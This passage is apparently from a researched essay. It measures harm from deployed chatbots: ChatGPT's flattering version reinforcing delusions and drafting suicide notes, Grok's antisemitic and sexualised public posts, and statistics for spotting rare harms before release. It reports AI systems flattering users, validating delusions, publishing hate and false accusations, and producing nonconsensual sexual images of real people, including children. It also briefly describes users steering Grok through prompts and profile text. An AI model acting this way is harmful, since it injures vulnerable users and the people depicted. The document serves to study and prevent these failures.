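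The improvement is also uneven. In *DelusionEval* (2026), GPT-4o attached grand significance to users or their ideas 45.1% of the time, compared with 6.7% for GPT-5.4. Positive affirmation fell less, from 88.6% to 61.7%. Affirmation is often harmless, but the café owner from the earlier example could still receive a lot of it.

In many of the remaining failures in Transluce's test, a user whose distress should be apparent asks for practical help with a farewell note or a story about suicide, and the model provides it. Axios' *Study* (2026) reports that models may now urge the user to seek support and supply the text in the same reply. Older models were more likely to supply it without the advice. One of the raters in *LLM Spirals of Delusion* noticed a similar mixture in GPT-5, which had "redirected the user and reinforced its delusion in one sentence".

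## Extremist posts and sexualised images published by Grok

A bad answer from ChatGPT normally reaches one person and affects others only through what that person then does. Grok can answer in private too, but people on X can tag its account under anyone's post, and its reply appears there in public. People who never asked Grok anything can then read the reply, copy it, or be described or pictured in it.

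### How a public reply reaches people

Most of Grok's replies reach few people. *Asking Grok* (Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs, 2026) examined 169,137 replies from the first three months after X integrated the chatbot in March 2025. The median reply appeared on a screen 44 times and got no likes, reposts or answers.

*@GrokSet* (Migliarini, Ercevik and colleagues, 2026) collected about 1.1 million posts from conversations involving Grok between March and October 2025, and Grok's replies averaged 38.8 likes. The sample may favour busy conversations, so the two studies aren't directly comparable. Still, if the typical reply gets no likes and the average is anywhere near 39, a small number of popular replies must get most of the likes.

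One reply praising Hitler had about 50,000 views, according to Ars Technica's *Grok praises Hitler, gives credit to Musk for removing “woke filters”*. It would take more than 1,100 typical replies to get as many views. The number of faulty replies is therefore a poor measure of exposure, because a company could quickly delete 99 out of 100 and miss the one that most people see. X deleted the reply about Hitler, which prevented further views of the original but did not undo earlier views or remove screenshots.

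A public reply can also harm someone who never reads it. In July 2025 Grok claimed to identify a woman in a screenshot from a video, tagged an X account as hers and accused her of celebrating the deaths of children in that month's floods in Texas. NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) traced what appears to be the same video to a TikTok post from 2021, four years before the floods. The X account also seemed to have no connection with her. The accusation was in a widely viewed thread, and she may not have known about it.

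### Sixteen hours in July 2025

Musk had been dissatisfied with Grok's answers for some time. In June he said Grok would be rewritten and asked X users for "divisive facts", and their suggestions included Holocaust denial, according to Axios' *Musk breaks silence on Grok's Nazi bender* (2025). On 4 July he announced that Grok had improved significantly. JNS's *Musk’s xAI apologizes after Grok posts antisemitic, violent content* reports that two days later xAI instructed Grok to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect".

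xAI blamed a different change for what followed. At about 11 PM Pacific time on 7 July, the company updated some of the code that a request passes through before it reaches the model. In its public statement, xAI (2025) explained that the update had accidentally added a set of old, discarded instructions to Grok's current ones. Staff later experimented with the instructions to find out which ones did the damage, and settled on three. One told Grok that it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Another told it to understand the tone, context and language of a post and reflect them in its answer. The third told it to reply like a human and keep the conversation engaging.

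These instructions made Grok's replies depend heavily on what people had already written. Suppose a user posts something hateful about Jews and tags Grok. Grok has instructions to match the post's tone, so it publishes a hateful reply. That reply becomes part of the thread, so the next person who tags Grok there presumably gives it more hateful text to match. Musk wrote that Grok had been "too eager to please and be manipulated", a description that would also fit ChatGPT's flattery.

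Migliarini and colleagues found a milder form of this weakness in Grok's ordinary behaviour. They reviewed 366 Grok replies that software had flagged as toxic. Most contained obscene language or casual insults, and they tended to follow a user's request to play a character or a user's abusive message.

On 8 July Grok praised Hitler, called itself "MechaHitler" after a video-game character and repeatedly used a stock phrase that antisemites attach to Jewish surnames. It also posted graphic sexual threats against a user, according to *Grok will no longer call itself Hitler*. Some people encouraged it. One far-right user asked for more examples of Jewish wrongdoing, and Grok supplied names. The user's request had 24,600 views in the copy that Gizmodo (2025) published.

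xAI's staff noticed the posts that morning and disabled the account's replies at about 3:13 PM. This was an easier job than OpenAI had faced in April, because xAI could silence one public account without moving hundreds of millions of people to another model. Users could still talk to Grok privately, as Gold, in *xAI issues lengthy apology for violent and antisemitic Grok social media posts*, reported for CNN. xAI maintained that the update had not affected any of its other services.

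xAI deleted posts and said it had taken action to block hate speech before Grok published it. On 12 July the company apologised for the "horrific behavior" and turned the account back on. By then it had removed the old instructions, retested Grok on the threads that had triggered the behaviour, and added new monitoring and pre-release checks. xAI already had a procedure for testing new models and then retesting them inside the public account. It did not explain how a change to the surrounding code had got past this procedure.

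References to the posts remained online after the posts were deleted. xAI had just released a new model, Grok 4. Because it had no surname, it searched the web when users asked for one, and the search returned a viral meme about "MechaHitler". Willison (2025) reproduced xAI's explanation of this on 15 July, a week after the original posts. The company changed the system prompt again to prevent it.

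### How many people saw the posts

Nobody seems to have published a reliable total for the July posts or their views. The closest count comes from Aaron Reichlin-Melnick of the American Immigration Council, who pointed out that Grok had used the antisemitic stock phrase hundreds of times. He also said this behaviour was not new, so some of those uses may have come before the update. The count also leaves out offensive posts that did not contain the phrase.

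Research datasets are little help in estimating how much toxic content Grok posted on 8 July. The software that Migliarini and colleagues used found no threats or attacks on anyone's identity in the Grok replies they collected from March to October, including July. The researchers warn that X may have removed the worst posts before they could collect them. They also deliberately reduced their sampling in July, and software of this kind can miss coded antisemitism. They classed only 0.09% of Grok's replies as toxic, but these limitations make that rate an unreliable estimate for 8 July.

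X could presumably count the posts, including deleted ones, and their views, but it has not always helped outsiders to do so. Marsh reports in *Sexualized images on X* that X blocked research by his organisation, AlgorithmWatch, into a related problem on the site.

### Doubts about xAI's explanation

Grok's problems began before the update, which restored its old instructions late on 7 July. On 5 July it had already repeated a familiar antisemitic claim, that Jewish people dominate the leadership of Hollywood studios.

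xAI also left its deliberate change to the system prompt out of the explanation. Lucas Hansen, a co-founder of the nonprofit CivAI, told Fortune (2025) that a change to the prompt accounted for Grok's shift to the right, though he dated it to Monday 7 July. The Decoder describes tests by the New York Times in which xAI's updates had moved Grok's answers further right on more than half the questions by 11 July. At some point xAI took the line about politically incorrect claims out of the prompt, but soon put it back.

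xAI emphasised that the fault was independent of the underlying language model (the foundation model), but Musk's own comments don't fit this very well. On 12 July, the day of the apology, he wrote in a post quoted by Maginative (2025) that he had spent several hours trying to solve the problem through the system prompt, and that "there is too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level".

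The historian Angus Johnston called xAI's explanations "easily falsified" and objected to the idea that users had simply manipulated Grok into posting offensive content, according to *xAI and Grok apologize for ‘horrific behavior’* (Ha, 2025). Engadget likewise reported that some of the Nazi references were unprompted. Before xAI published its statement, Talia Ringer, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, thought it likely that the company had quietly launched Grok 4 early, according to Value the Markets' *Musk's xAI scrubs inappropriate posts after Grok chatbot makes antisemitic comments*. No public evidence has confirmed this.

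xAI's explanation is still the best available account of why Grok became so much worse on 8 July. The timing fits, and the company's engineers could test the idea directly by adding and removing the instructions. It is less convincing as an account of why Grok was so easy to tip over. The old instructions don't mention Jews or Hitler, so the model must have learned to connect them with being engaging and politically incorrect from somewhere else, such as its training data or the posts in front of it. And although xAI brought the instructions back by accident, somebody had presumably written them for Grok on purpose.

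Removing them did not make Grok good at rejecting antisemitism. The Anti-Defamation League, an American organisation that campaigns against antisemitism, tested six models in more than 25,000 conversations between August and October 2025. Punto Informatico's *Grok è il chatbot più antisemita* reports that Grok came last, with 21 points out of 100. 24tv.ua's *Grok назвали найбільш антисемітським на ринку штучного інтелекту* reports that the best model, Anthropic's Claude, scored 80 and Meta's Llama scored 31. The test measured how well models recognise and rebut antisemitic ideas when a user raises them. A low score is different from praising Hitler under a stranger's post, but a model with a low score has less protection if another bad instruction gets through.

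### White genocide and Tay

In May 2025 Grok brought up a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa in answers to all sorts of questions on X. *xAI updated Grok to be more ‘politically incorrect’* reports that it did so under a video of a cat drinking water and in reply to a question about SpongeBob SquarePants. A South African court and experts have rejected the claim that such a genocide is taking place, though Musk has often promoted it. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the system prompt and, Gold reports, attributed that change to a rogue employee.

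Users had not provoked these replies, so the May fault did not come from Grok copying their tone. As in July, though, a few added words changed Grok's replies across X all at once, with no new model and no gradual rollout.

After the May episode, xAI began publishing Grok's system prompts. This was of some use in July, because outsiders could read the new line about politically incorrect claims. They presumably could not see the discarded instructions, which came in through other code.

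Public chatbots had failed like this long before Grok. On 23 March 2016, Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that imitated a young American, on Twitter (now X). Users soon got it to post racist abuse and praise of Hitler, partly by telling it to repeat their words. Microsoft took Tay offline after about 16 hours and apologised, blaming a coordinated attack by some users.

Tay and the 2025 version of Grok published very similar kinds of posts for a similar length of time before correction. Tay's users exploited a weakness that Microsoft had overlooked, while Grok's instructions told it to reflect its users' tone. By 2025 xAI had nine years of warning that a company should expect some people to try for the worst possible result if it lets the public influence what a chatbot publishes.

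### Undressing people on request

In May 2025, seven months before the surge in sexualised images that drew worldwide attention, the news site 404 Media reported that Grok would "Remove Her Clothes" in public on X. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (2026) cites the article.

It is uncertain when that surge began. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Live Coverage*, cites an analysis by the newsletter Garbage Day which found that more users were already getting such pictures from Grok on 20 to 22 December 2025. On 24 December Musk announced a feature for editing images and videos on X. It let users edit pictures that other people had posted, without those people's permission or knowledge. The Independent's *Grok flooded X with over 3 million sexualized images* dates the feature's arrival to 29 December.

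Users made sexualised images by replying to a woman's photograph with a short request to put her in a bikini or remove her clothes. Grok published the altered picture under her own post, where her friends and followers might see it. Some users went on to ask for images of injury and humiliation. An online creator whose picture users had altered told The Cut that it felt like a "digital version" of a "sexual assault", according to Harrison Dupré. Users also made a picture of a Holocaust survivor in a bikini covered with swastikas.

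On 31 December Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini. Grok had posted 311,762 images in the previous nine days. In the nine days from 31 December it posted more than 4.4 million, about 14 times as many. Musk's post may not have been the only reason, since the trend was already growing, but it showed the feature to a huge audience and treated it as a joke.

He responded to the controversy with a laughing emoji on 2 January. The next day he warned that anyone who used Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it. The warning put the responsibility on users, although Grok was making and publishing the pictures.

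News reports sometimes mistook Grok's output for a response from the company. The Daily Beast's *Elon Musk's X Admits Grok AI Created Twisted Child Images* quotes an apology that a user had told Grok to write. The apology, signed "Sincerely, Grok", was for an image of two young girls.

### Three million images or 1.8 million

The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group that studies online abuse, estimated that Grok had produced about three million sexualised images in 11 days. Its researchers drew a random sample of 20,000 from the roughly 4.6 million images that Grok had posted publicly on X. They used an AI tool to help sort the sample, and then applied the proportions to the whole. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reproduces the results:

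| Kind of image | Number in the sample | Share of the sample | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexualised, adults and children | 12,995 | 65% | 3,002,712 |
| Sexualised, probably showing children | 101 | 0.5% | 23,338 |

The totals are less exact than their final digits suggest. With a sample of 20,000 images, sampling error could shift the larger estimate by only about 30,000 either way. The estimate for children rests on 101 pictures, so sampling error alone leaves a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000. Misclassified images could add to the uncertainty, particularly because a person's age can be hard to judge from a picture.

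The estimate depends far more on the definition of "sexualised" than on chance. According to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*, the term covered realistic pictures of people in sexual positions or situations, pictures showing sexual fluids, and pictures of people in underwear, swimwear or similarly revealing clothes. Musk's picture of himself in a bikini would therefore count. The group did not examine the requests or the original photographs, so it could not tell whether Grok had edited a real picture or invented one, whether the original was already sexualised, or whether the person had consented.

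Conger and colleagues made a separate estimate for the New York Times. They obtained the number of images from Tweet Binder, a company that collects posts on X. They then ran 525,000 images from 1 to 7 January through two AI models, one to find pictures of women and one to identify which of those were sexual. Reporters checked a selection by hand.

| | CCDH | New York Times |
|---|---|---|
| Period | 29 December to 8 January | 31 December to 8 January |
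| Images Grok posted | About 4.6 million | More than 4.4 million |
| Images examined | 20,000 | 525,000 |
| People counted | Men, women and children | Women |
| Share judged sexualised | 65% | At least 41% |
| Estimate | About 3 million | At least 1.8 million |

The two extra days explain little of the gap. If the newspaper's 41% applied to all 4.6 million images, its estimate would rise only to about 1.9 million. Nearly all the difference comes from the share of images that each method counted. The newspaper left out men and chose a cautious figure, while CCDH included everyone and counted swimwear.

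The effect of leaving out men is harder to separate from the effect of using a stricter standard. The Independent credits CCDH with a figure of almost two million for women, which would mean the two methods gave nearly the same result for them. But the same article also gives the newspaper's 1.8 million, and may have confused the two figures.

Other estimates are lower. The researcher Genevieve Oh counted about 6,700 sexually suggestive or undressed images an hour over 24 hours on 5 and 6 January, compared with hourly averages of about 11,400 from CCDH's total and 8,300 from the newspaper's. Indicator reports that the company Copyleaks found roughly one nonconsensual sexualised image a minute on 31 December. Copyleaks called this figure conservative, and it covered only the images the company had observed.

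Even the newspaper's minimum is far higher than the total on Mr. Deepfakes, one of the largest forums for fake sexual images, which hosted 43,000 videos of 3,800 people at its peak in 2023. Many of Grok's bikini pictures were much less explicit than those videos, so the totals don't measure equal amounts of harm. But Grok put its pictures into ordinary conversations, while people had to seek out the forum.

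None of these estimates measures how many people Grok depicted or how often people viewed the pictures. They also leave out everything people made privately in Grok's app and on its website.

### What the January fixes left possible

X restricted image-making to paying customers on 8 January, according to Conger and colleagues, or on 9 January, according to several other reports. Harrison Dupré cites WIRED's reporting that Grok's website continued to produce graphic sexual images for free, including some that appeared to show children.

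On 14 January, X announced the block on Grok's account and said that it and xAI would also stop users from generating pictures of real people in bikinis or underwear where such pictures were illegal. But the next day, several news organisations found that Grok's separate app and website could still produce realistic nude images of real people, even in Britain.

LiFO's *Το X επιτρέπει ακόμη την ανάρτηση σεξουαλικού περιεχομένου* reports that Guardian journalists used the app to turn photographs of clothed women into short videos of them undressing, then posted the videos on X. X had stopped Grok's account from publishing such material, but users could still make it elsewhere and upload it. Indicator reports that the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that works to remove child abuse images, also found sexual images of children aged 11 to 13 that people had made with the app.

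Reuters made the most systematic check of what Grok would still do. In January, nine of its journalists uploaded clothed photographs of themselves and colleagues and asked for sexualised or humiliating versions, often warning that the person did not consent. Dagens' *Despite controversies and restrictions, Grok still generates nonconsensual sexualized images* reports that Grok complied with 45 of 55 requests, and in 31 of those cases the journalists had told it that the person was particularly vulnerable. Five days later it complied with 29 of 43. The fall from 82% to 67% could easily be chance with so few requests. Chatbots from OpenAI, Google and Meta consistently refused similar requests, so preventing the problem was technically possible at the time.

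On 15 January, about 29 of the 101 sexualised images of children in CCDH's sample (29%) were still accessible on X. One was an altered version of a schoolgirl's selfie. If the sample was typical, nearly 6,800 such images were still accessible across the site. Even after X had removed a post, the image often remained available to anyone with its direct web address.

The Canadian Centre for Child Protection identified 65 cases in which Grok had made sexualised or exploitative images involving children before X tightened its restrictions, according to Digital Trends' *Child abuse material continues to surface on X despite Elon Musk’s promises* (2026). The authorities already knew some of these children as abuse victims. Other people were already circulating images of these victims, and Grok added new ones.

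### Recurrences in 2026

Anews' *Grok is in trouble again due to Deepfake content* (2026) reports that by April users were finding new ways around the January limits. In June WIRED found dozens of nonconsensual sexual deepfakes still accessible on Grok's website. They showed celebrities and an elected American politician, according to Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026), and instructions for getting round the restrictions were circulating publicly. Dozens is far fewer than the millions in January, but that figure counts only what journalists found.

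Grok posted offensive text again in August, when users discovered that they could manipulate it through the description on an X profile. It published a false and obscene accusation against Musk, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's AI Chatbot Grok Rants* (2026). The cause differed from that of July 2025, but in both cases text written by users shaped Grok's public posts.

In November several plaintiffs alleged that Grok had made naked images from photographs of them as children (Hutchinson, 2026, *Elon Musk’s Grok AI faces legal challenges over nudification*). Virginia and Oregon also sued over sexualised images (Barmann, 2026, *Two States File Lawsuits Against X and SpaceX Over Sexualized Images*). The states allege that Grok had a "spicy mode" built to produce nudity (Scripps News, 2026, *Lawsuits allege Musk’s Grok AI had 'spicy mode' built to produce nudity*). If that is right, at least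 some of the sexual images came from a feature that worked as its makers intended, and better testing would have prevented them only if the company was also willing to remove the feature.

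## Estimating how much harm a short exposure does

Nobody seems to have published an estimate of the total harm HH did in its five days. The calculation would be simple if the numbers were available:

excess harm = people exposed × added chance of harm per person × severity, summed over the days of the window, plus residual harm

In symbols, this is H = Σ(Nₜ × Δpₜ × S) + R. Nₜ is the number of people who use the faulty version on day t. Δpₜ is the chance that a given user is harmed during a day with that version, minus the chance that they would have been harmed that day without it. For most HH users, the comparison is a day with GG. S is the severity of the harm up to the version's removal, and R is the residual harm after it.

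Each kind of harm needs its own total. Suppose, with invented numbers, that over the five days HH gave each of 500 million people an extra one-in-a-million chance of a psychiatric emergency and an extra one-in-a-thousand chance of wasting $20 on a silly purchase. On average, that would cause 500 emergencies and waste $10 million, and there is no obvious way to convert one into the other.

For ChatGPT, the number of people exposed is the term we know best, but only as a weekly total. OpenAI has not published how many people used HH each day or how quickly they moved to it during the two-day rollout. The severity of individual cases is often clear, and lawsuits and medical reports show some of the residual harm. The added chance of harm is almost entirely unknown, and if it is uncertain by a factor of a thousand, the estimate of total harm is too.

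The same term is easier to estimate for Grok's sexualised images, because a picture that undresses a real woman without her consent wrongs her whatever anyone does next. The estimates of two or three million images therefore measure harm more closely than any count of ChatGPT's users does.

### What OpenAI counted

In October 2025 OpenAI estimated how many ChatGPT users show signs of three kinds of trouble in a given week. The counts below assume 800 million weekly users, the total at the time. The Daily Aus' *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress each week* gives the first two counts.

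| Sign | Share of weekly users | People | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 0.01% |
| Explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.05%, including implicit signs of suicidal thoughts |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.03% |

The rows overlap, because some people show more than one sign.

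These are counts of people in distress, not of people ChatGPT harmed. The first row would include someone who was already manic before telling ChatGPT about it and then took its advice to see a doctor, even though the chatbot helped. The man with the cold-soup café is in none of the rows because he was calm while he lost his savings. Attachment to ChatGPT is closer to an effect of the product, since it requires using ChatGPT, but some attached users may be no worse off. The estimates also date from six months after HH, so they can't show what HH changed.

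False positives are also a problem. OpenAI has to search an enormous number of conversations for a few worrying ones, and a search broad enough to find most of those will also flag some harmless ones. The company compares this to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a very accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. The next table compares two detectors, using invented error rates, to show how false positives affect a count. Both detectors examine a million users and catch 80% of the real cases.

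| Healthy users wrongly flagged | Real cases | Real cases flagged | False alarms | Total flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 750 | 600 | 100 | 700 |
| 1 in 2,000 | 250 | 200 | 500 | 700 |

Both detectors report a rate of 0.07%, but one population has three times as many real cases as the other. OpenAI did not publish its detector's error rates, and it warned that its estimates "may change materially" as its methods improve.

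Drug-safety specialists have the same difficulty. Hammad, Davis and Afsar (2024), in *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, describe a checklist for deciding whether a drug already on sale has injured a patient's liver. The checklist is reliable when it rules the drug out, but it is wrong three times out of four when it indicates that the drug was the cause.

Companies may also be unwilling to publish unflattering numbers. Raicu's *About Chatbot Psychosis* quotes Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, warning that AI companies are more inclined to release analyses that reflect well on them. OpenAI's announcement led with its improvements, but a company interested only in its image would hardly have volunteered a figure that newspapers could report as more than a million suicidal users a week.

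### Newer figures

OpenAI does not appear to have updated these percentages. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (February 2026) gives a new total of more than 900 million weekly users but no new rates of distress. Its *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (September 2026) puts the total above a billion and presents a test of 1,215 invented conversations. Emergencies make up 28.3% of these conversations, but Diario TI's *OpenAI pone a prueba las respuestas de la IA sobre salud mental* notes that the mix of topics does not match what people discuss with ChatGPT.

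The best newer data come from a different chatbot, Anthropic's Claude. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used AI models to classify 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week of December 2025. The models classified 0.076% of them as having a severe potential to distort the user's view of reality, for example because Claude had confirmed a delusion. At that rate, a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 of these daily.

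Unlike OpenAI, the researchers also looked for signs that the damage had happened, such as a user acting on a false belief, and found such signs in 0.048% of conversations. They think the true rate is probably higher, because a user who acts on bad advice may never return to mention it. But false positives could have made the measured rate too high. The classifier came within one severity level of the human rating more than 95% of the time, but the scale has only four levels, so rating a moderate case as severe would still count as a match.

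These rates don't transfer easily to ChatGPT. About 40% of the Claude conversations concerned software development, and fewer than 1% of those had a moderate or severe potential for any of the harms in the study. The figure was about 8% for conversations about relationships and lifestyle. A chatbot that people use less for programming and more for relationship advice could have a much higher overall rate even if the model were the same. The formula also requires the difference in rates between two versions of ChatGPT, whereas the study measures rates for Claude.

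Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026) published the Vanderbilt results in October, in *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*. The hospital's records contain 28 cases of AI psychosis, which amount to 0.013% of the 215,712 patients receiving mental health care. This is a share of patients over more than three years, while OpenAI's similar figure of 0.01% is a share of messages, so the similarity means little, although the researchers suggest that their rate converges with OpenAI's figures. The match between OpenAI's other figure and the Danish records, where 38 patients are 0.07% of the total, means equally little.

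### Why small tests miss rare harms

Suppose a company tries a new version on 10,000 people and none of them comes to harm. If the true chance of harm is p, the chance of seeing no case among n people is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. The company can therefore be 95% confident only that the rate is below about 3 in 10,000, which would still allow up to 150,000 cases among 500 million users. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and drug companies use it when a suspected side effect never appeared in their trials.

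Testers would probably not encounter a rarer harm at all. If the true rate is 1 in 100,000, the chance of at least one case among 10,000 testers is 1 − 0.99999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 10%. A full release to 500 million people would produce 5,000 cases. The company would need about 300,000 testers to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one case before release. These figures are all illustrative because nobody knows the real rate.

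A trial can also include a case of harm without anyone recognising it. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, advises asking how thoroughly a trial looked for harm, how many people it included and how long it followed them. In HH's A/B test, a tester who became manic and used ChatGPT every night would have counted as a success.

One case would not have proved much either, because people also fall ill for reasons unrelated to a chatbot. Hammad and colleagues give the example of a drug trial that followed 6,000 patients for six months and saw no liver failure. The rule of three gives an upper limit of one case per 1,000 patients a year. If liver failure normally affects one person in 100,000 a year, the trial has ruled out only a risk more than 100 times the normal one.

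The serious harm from HH was rare, but the flattery that might cause it was common enough for users to notice within a day. A test of a few hundred prompts would probably have been enough to measure the flattery before release. A company that knows how flattery leads to harm can use such a measurement to stop a release without waiting for the harm to occur.

Testing is harder when bad answers are rare. A chatbot might refuse to explain how to make a poison 999 times and comply the next time, so a test that submits each prompt only once will nearly always miss the bad answer. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, instead estimate each prompt's probability of producing a bad answer. If the probabilities are p₁, p₂, …, pₙ, the chance of at least one bad answer is 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ). If each of 10,000 prompts has a one in 1,000 chance of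 producing a bad answer, at least one is almost certain.

Much of the danger comes from the few riskiest prompts, and a larger set will usually contain riskier ones. The researchers found that they could predict this increase. They convert each probability p to a score, −log(−log p), and the highest scores rise roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of the number of prompts. They fit the line to the ten riskiest prompts in a small test and extend it to the size of the release. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the risk of the riskiest prompt among 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about dangerous chemical and biological instructions were within a factor of ten of the actual value.

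An error of a factor of ten is large, but a company could still use such a forecast to judge whether to expect no failures or thousands. The method's main weakness is that it assumes people will ask the same sorts of things after release as in the test. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) also reports reliable forecasts for unseen prompts, but it used 30% of a set of 7,725 prompts to predict the risk from the other 70%, which is a much smaller step than predicting from a test to a worldwide release. Both methods predict bad answers, and the number of people harmed depends on who receives them.

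### A week-long trial and a three-day release

User-days, the number of people multiplied by the days of use, combine the size of an exposure with its length. A seven-day trial on 1% of 500 million users has 35 million user-days. A three-day release to all of them has 1.5 billion, about 43 times as many. The full release would reach the trial's total in about an hour and 40 minutes.

If one user-day in ten million led to serious harm, the trial would produce three or four cases and the release would produce 150. These figures are again illustrations, and both are too high because they treat all weekly users as daily users.

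Counting user-days also treats one person's week of use the same as one day each for seven people. That is reasonable for harm that a single reply can do, such as giving a wrong dose, but it is a poor assumption for a delusion that builds up over weeks. The longer trial might reveal such a delusion even if the much larger release did not.

### Why reported cases understate the total

Digital Trends' *ChatGPT's yes-man era may finally be coming to an end* cites a Wall Street Journal count of at least seven suicides, one murder-suicide and one mass shooting linked to long ChatGPT conversations in 2025. The count covers only cases that reached a newspaper. A family may never open the dead person's chats, and a person who still believes the delusion sees nothing to report. Someone who recovers may be too embarrassed to tell anyone, and the man who lost his savings may blame the soup market rather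 than the chatbot.

Doctors also miss cases, since clinicians in the Danish hospital system don't routinely ask patients about chatbots, according to PsyPost. *Potentially harmful consequences of artificial intelligence (AI) chatbot use*, the paper on those clinicians' notes, relied on notes containing the word "chatbot" or "ChatGPT", so a note about a patient who "talks to an AI at night" would not have counted.

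Surveys of ordinary people can find cases that no doctor saw. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist, estimated on his blog Astral Codex Ten that AI psychosis affects between one person in 100,000 and one in 10,000 each year, depending on how strictly one defines it (*In Search Of AI Psychosis*). According to lennxa's *in search of ai psychosis*, he asked readers about their friends and family and received 4,156 responses. The blog's readers are not a random sample, and they can't know everything about their friends and family.

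If Alexander's rates applied to 500 million ChatGPT users and cases were spread evenly over the year, there would be roughly 70 to 700 new cases every five days across all versions. HH's share would be only the cases it added, some of which would have appeared weeks later.

### Why raw totals may overstate the chatbot's share

Any group of 500 million people includes many who are ill or about to be. If 30 people in 100,000 develop psychosis for the first time each year, a realistic rate, then about 2,000 ChatGPT users would have developed it during HH's five days even if the chatbot had been flawless. Some of them would have told the chatbot about their new beliefs.

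Andy Masley uses a similar argument to play down the danger. If a billion people use chatbots weekly and one in 444 is prone to religious delusions, about 2.25 million users are prone to them. Masley admits that nobody has good numbers, but he assumes that 10,000 people believe a chatbot is God and finds this unsurprising given the 2.25 million. The comparison is a good reason not to blame chatbots for every strange belief that appears in a chat. But it doesn't show that chatbots cause no additional delusions, because a chatbot might trigger one in someone who was only prone to it.

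Heavy chatbot use can also result from illness rather than cause it. Medical researchers call the equivalent problem with drugs confounding by indication. Hammad and colleagues point out that people who take antidepressants may have more suicidal thoughts because doctors prescribe the drugs to people with severe depression.

Publicity also increases the count. Aarhus University attributes part of the growth in Danish cases to staff becoming more aware of the technology. JMIR Publications' *The Society of Digital Psychiatry AI Psychosis Survey Results* reports that a third of the mental health professionals who responded had already encountered AI psychosis. But the survey received only 97 submissions, and members of a digital psychiatry society are presumably more likely than most to look for it.

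Under-reporting and background illness don't necessarily cancel out. For example, reporters and doctors might have found only one case in a hundred, and a chatbot might have made the difference in only one in ten of those. Nobody has good figures for either fraction.

### The missing comparison

Comparing the months before and after a release is not enough to show how much harm the release caused. Sharma and colleagues found that troubling conversations became more common in the feedback Claude's users submitted between late 2024 and late 2025, particularly after May, when Anthropic released new models. They could not tell whether the new models caused the increase, because different people may have started to send feedback, or users may have come to trust the chatbot more.

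OpenAI could make a much better comparison using its A/B test of HH. If the company assigned users to the two versions at random, as is normal, the two groups should have had the same proportion of lonely, sleepless or already delusional people. Any later difference beyond what chance would produce would then be due to HH. OpenAI could run its October detector on the conversations it still holds from both groups, and follow the same people for several months.

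The test may well have been large enough. Suppose that 0.07% of users on the earlier version showed signs of psychosis or mania, and that HH raised this by a tenth, to 0.077%. A test with 2.4 million people in each group would have an 80% chance of detecting that rise, by the standard formula for comparing two proportions. ChatGPT had 500 million users at the time, so 1% of them was 5 million people. Across all users, the same rise would mean 35,000 more people with such signs in a week.

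Smaller effects would be much harder to detect. A relative rise of 1%, from 0.07% to 0.0707%, would still mean 3,500 more people, but detecting it would take two groups of about 225 million users each, which together is nearly everyone who used ChatGPT. Even with full access to the company's data, researchers might be unable to distinguish a few thousand extra cases from none.

The detector could also mislead. Random errors that affect both groups equally would make HH's effect look smaller than it was. More seriously, people may confide strange beliefs more readily to a chatbot that welcomes them, so the detector could flag the HH group more often even if that group were no more ill. Human reviewers who did not know which version a person had used could check part of the sample, but they would see only what people chose to type.

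For that reason, researchers need to match the conversations with what happened outside them. UCSF's *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis* describes a plan by psychiatrists in San Francisco and at Stanford to compare patients' chat logs with their psychiatric histories and treatment records. This could show whether symptoms or heavy use came first. But everyone in the study will be a patient. To work out how much HH raised the risk of a crisis, researchers would also need to follow people who used HH and stayed well, and people who used a different version.

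Outsiders cannot make that comparison without the companies' help. Tech Policy Press blames much of the current lack of knowledge on the companies' deliberate secrecy. Sharing data is possible, since OpenAI and Anthropic gave Transluce anonymised information about how people use their chatbots for mental health support, to make its simulated conversations more realistic. It would be harder to get them to share results from people who received HH and people who did not.

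## Ways to reduce exposure before a fault is found

A company can reduce the harm from a faulty version without knowing how much it harms each user. It can catch the fault before release, give the version to fewer people at first, or notice the fault and withdraw the version sooner. On 2 May 2025, a few days after withdrawing HH, OpenAI promised several changes of this kind. It would formally treat deception, hallucination (stating false things as fact), and problems with personality or reliability as reasons to block a launch. It would also block a launch if testers had a bad impression of the version, even when the A/B results looked good. It would test for sycophancy, improve its other tests, sometimes let volunteers try a version first, and announce even subtle changes along with their known limitations.

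Nearly everything on the list concerns the time before release. It includes no promise to roll back faster or to tell people that they had used a faulty version.

### Tests that can block a launch

A test that blocks a launch prevents any exposure to that version's faults, but it also prevents whatever good the version would have done.

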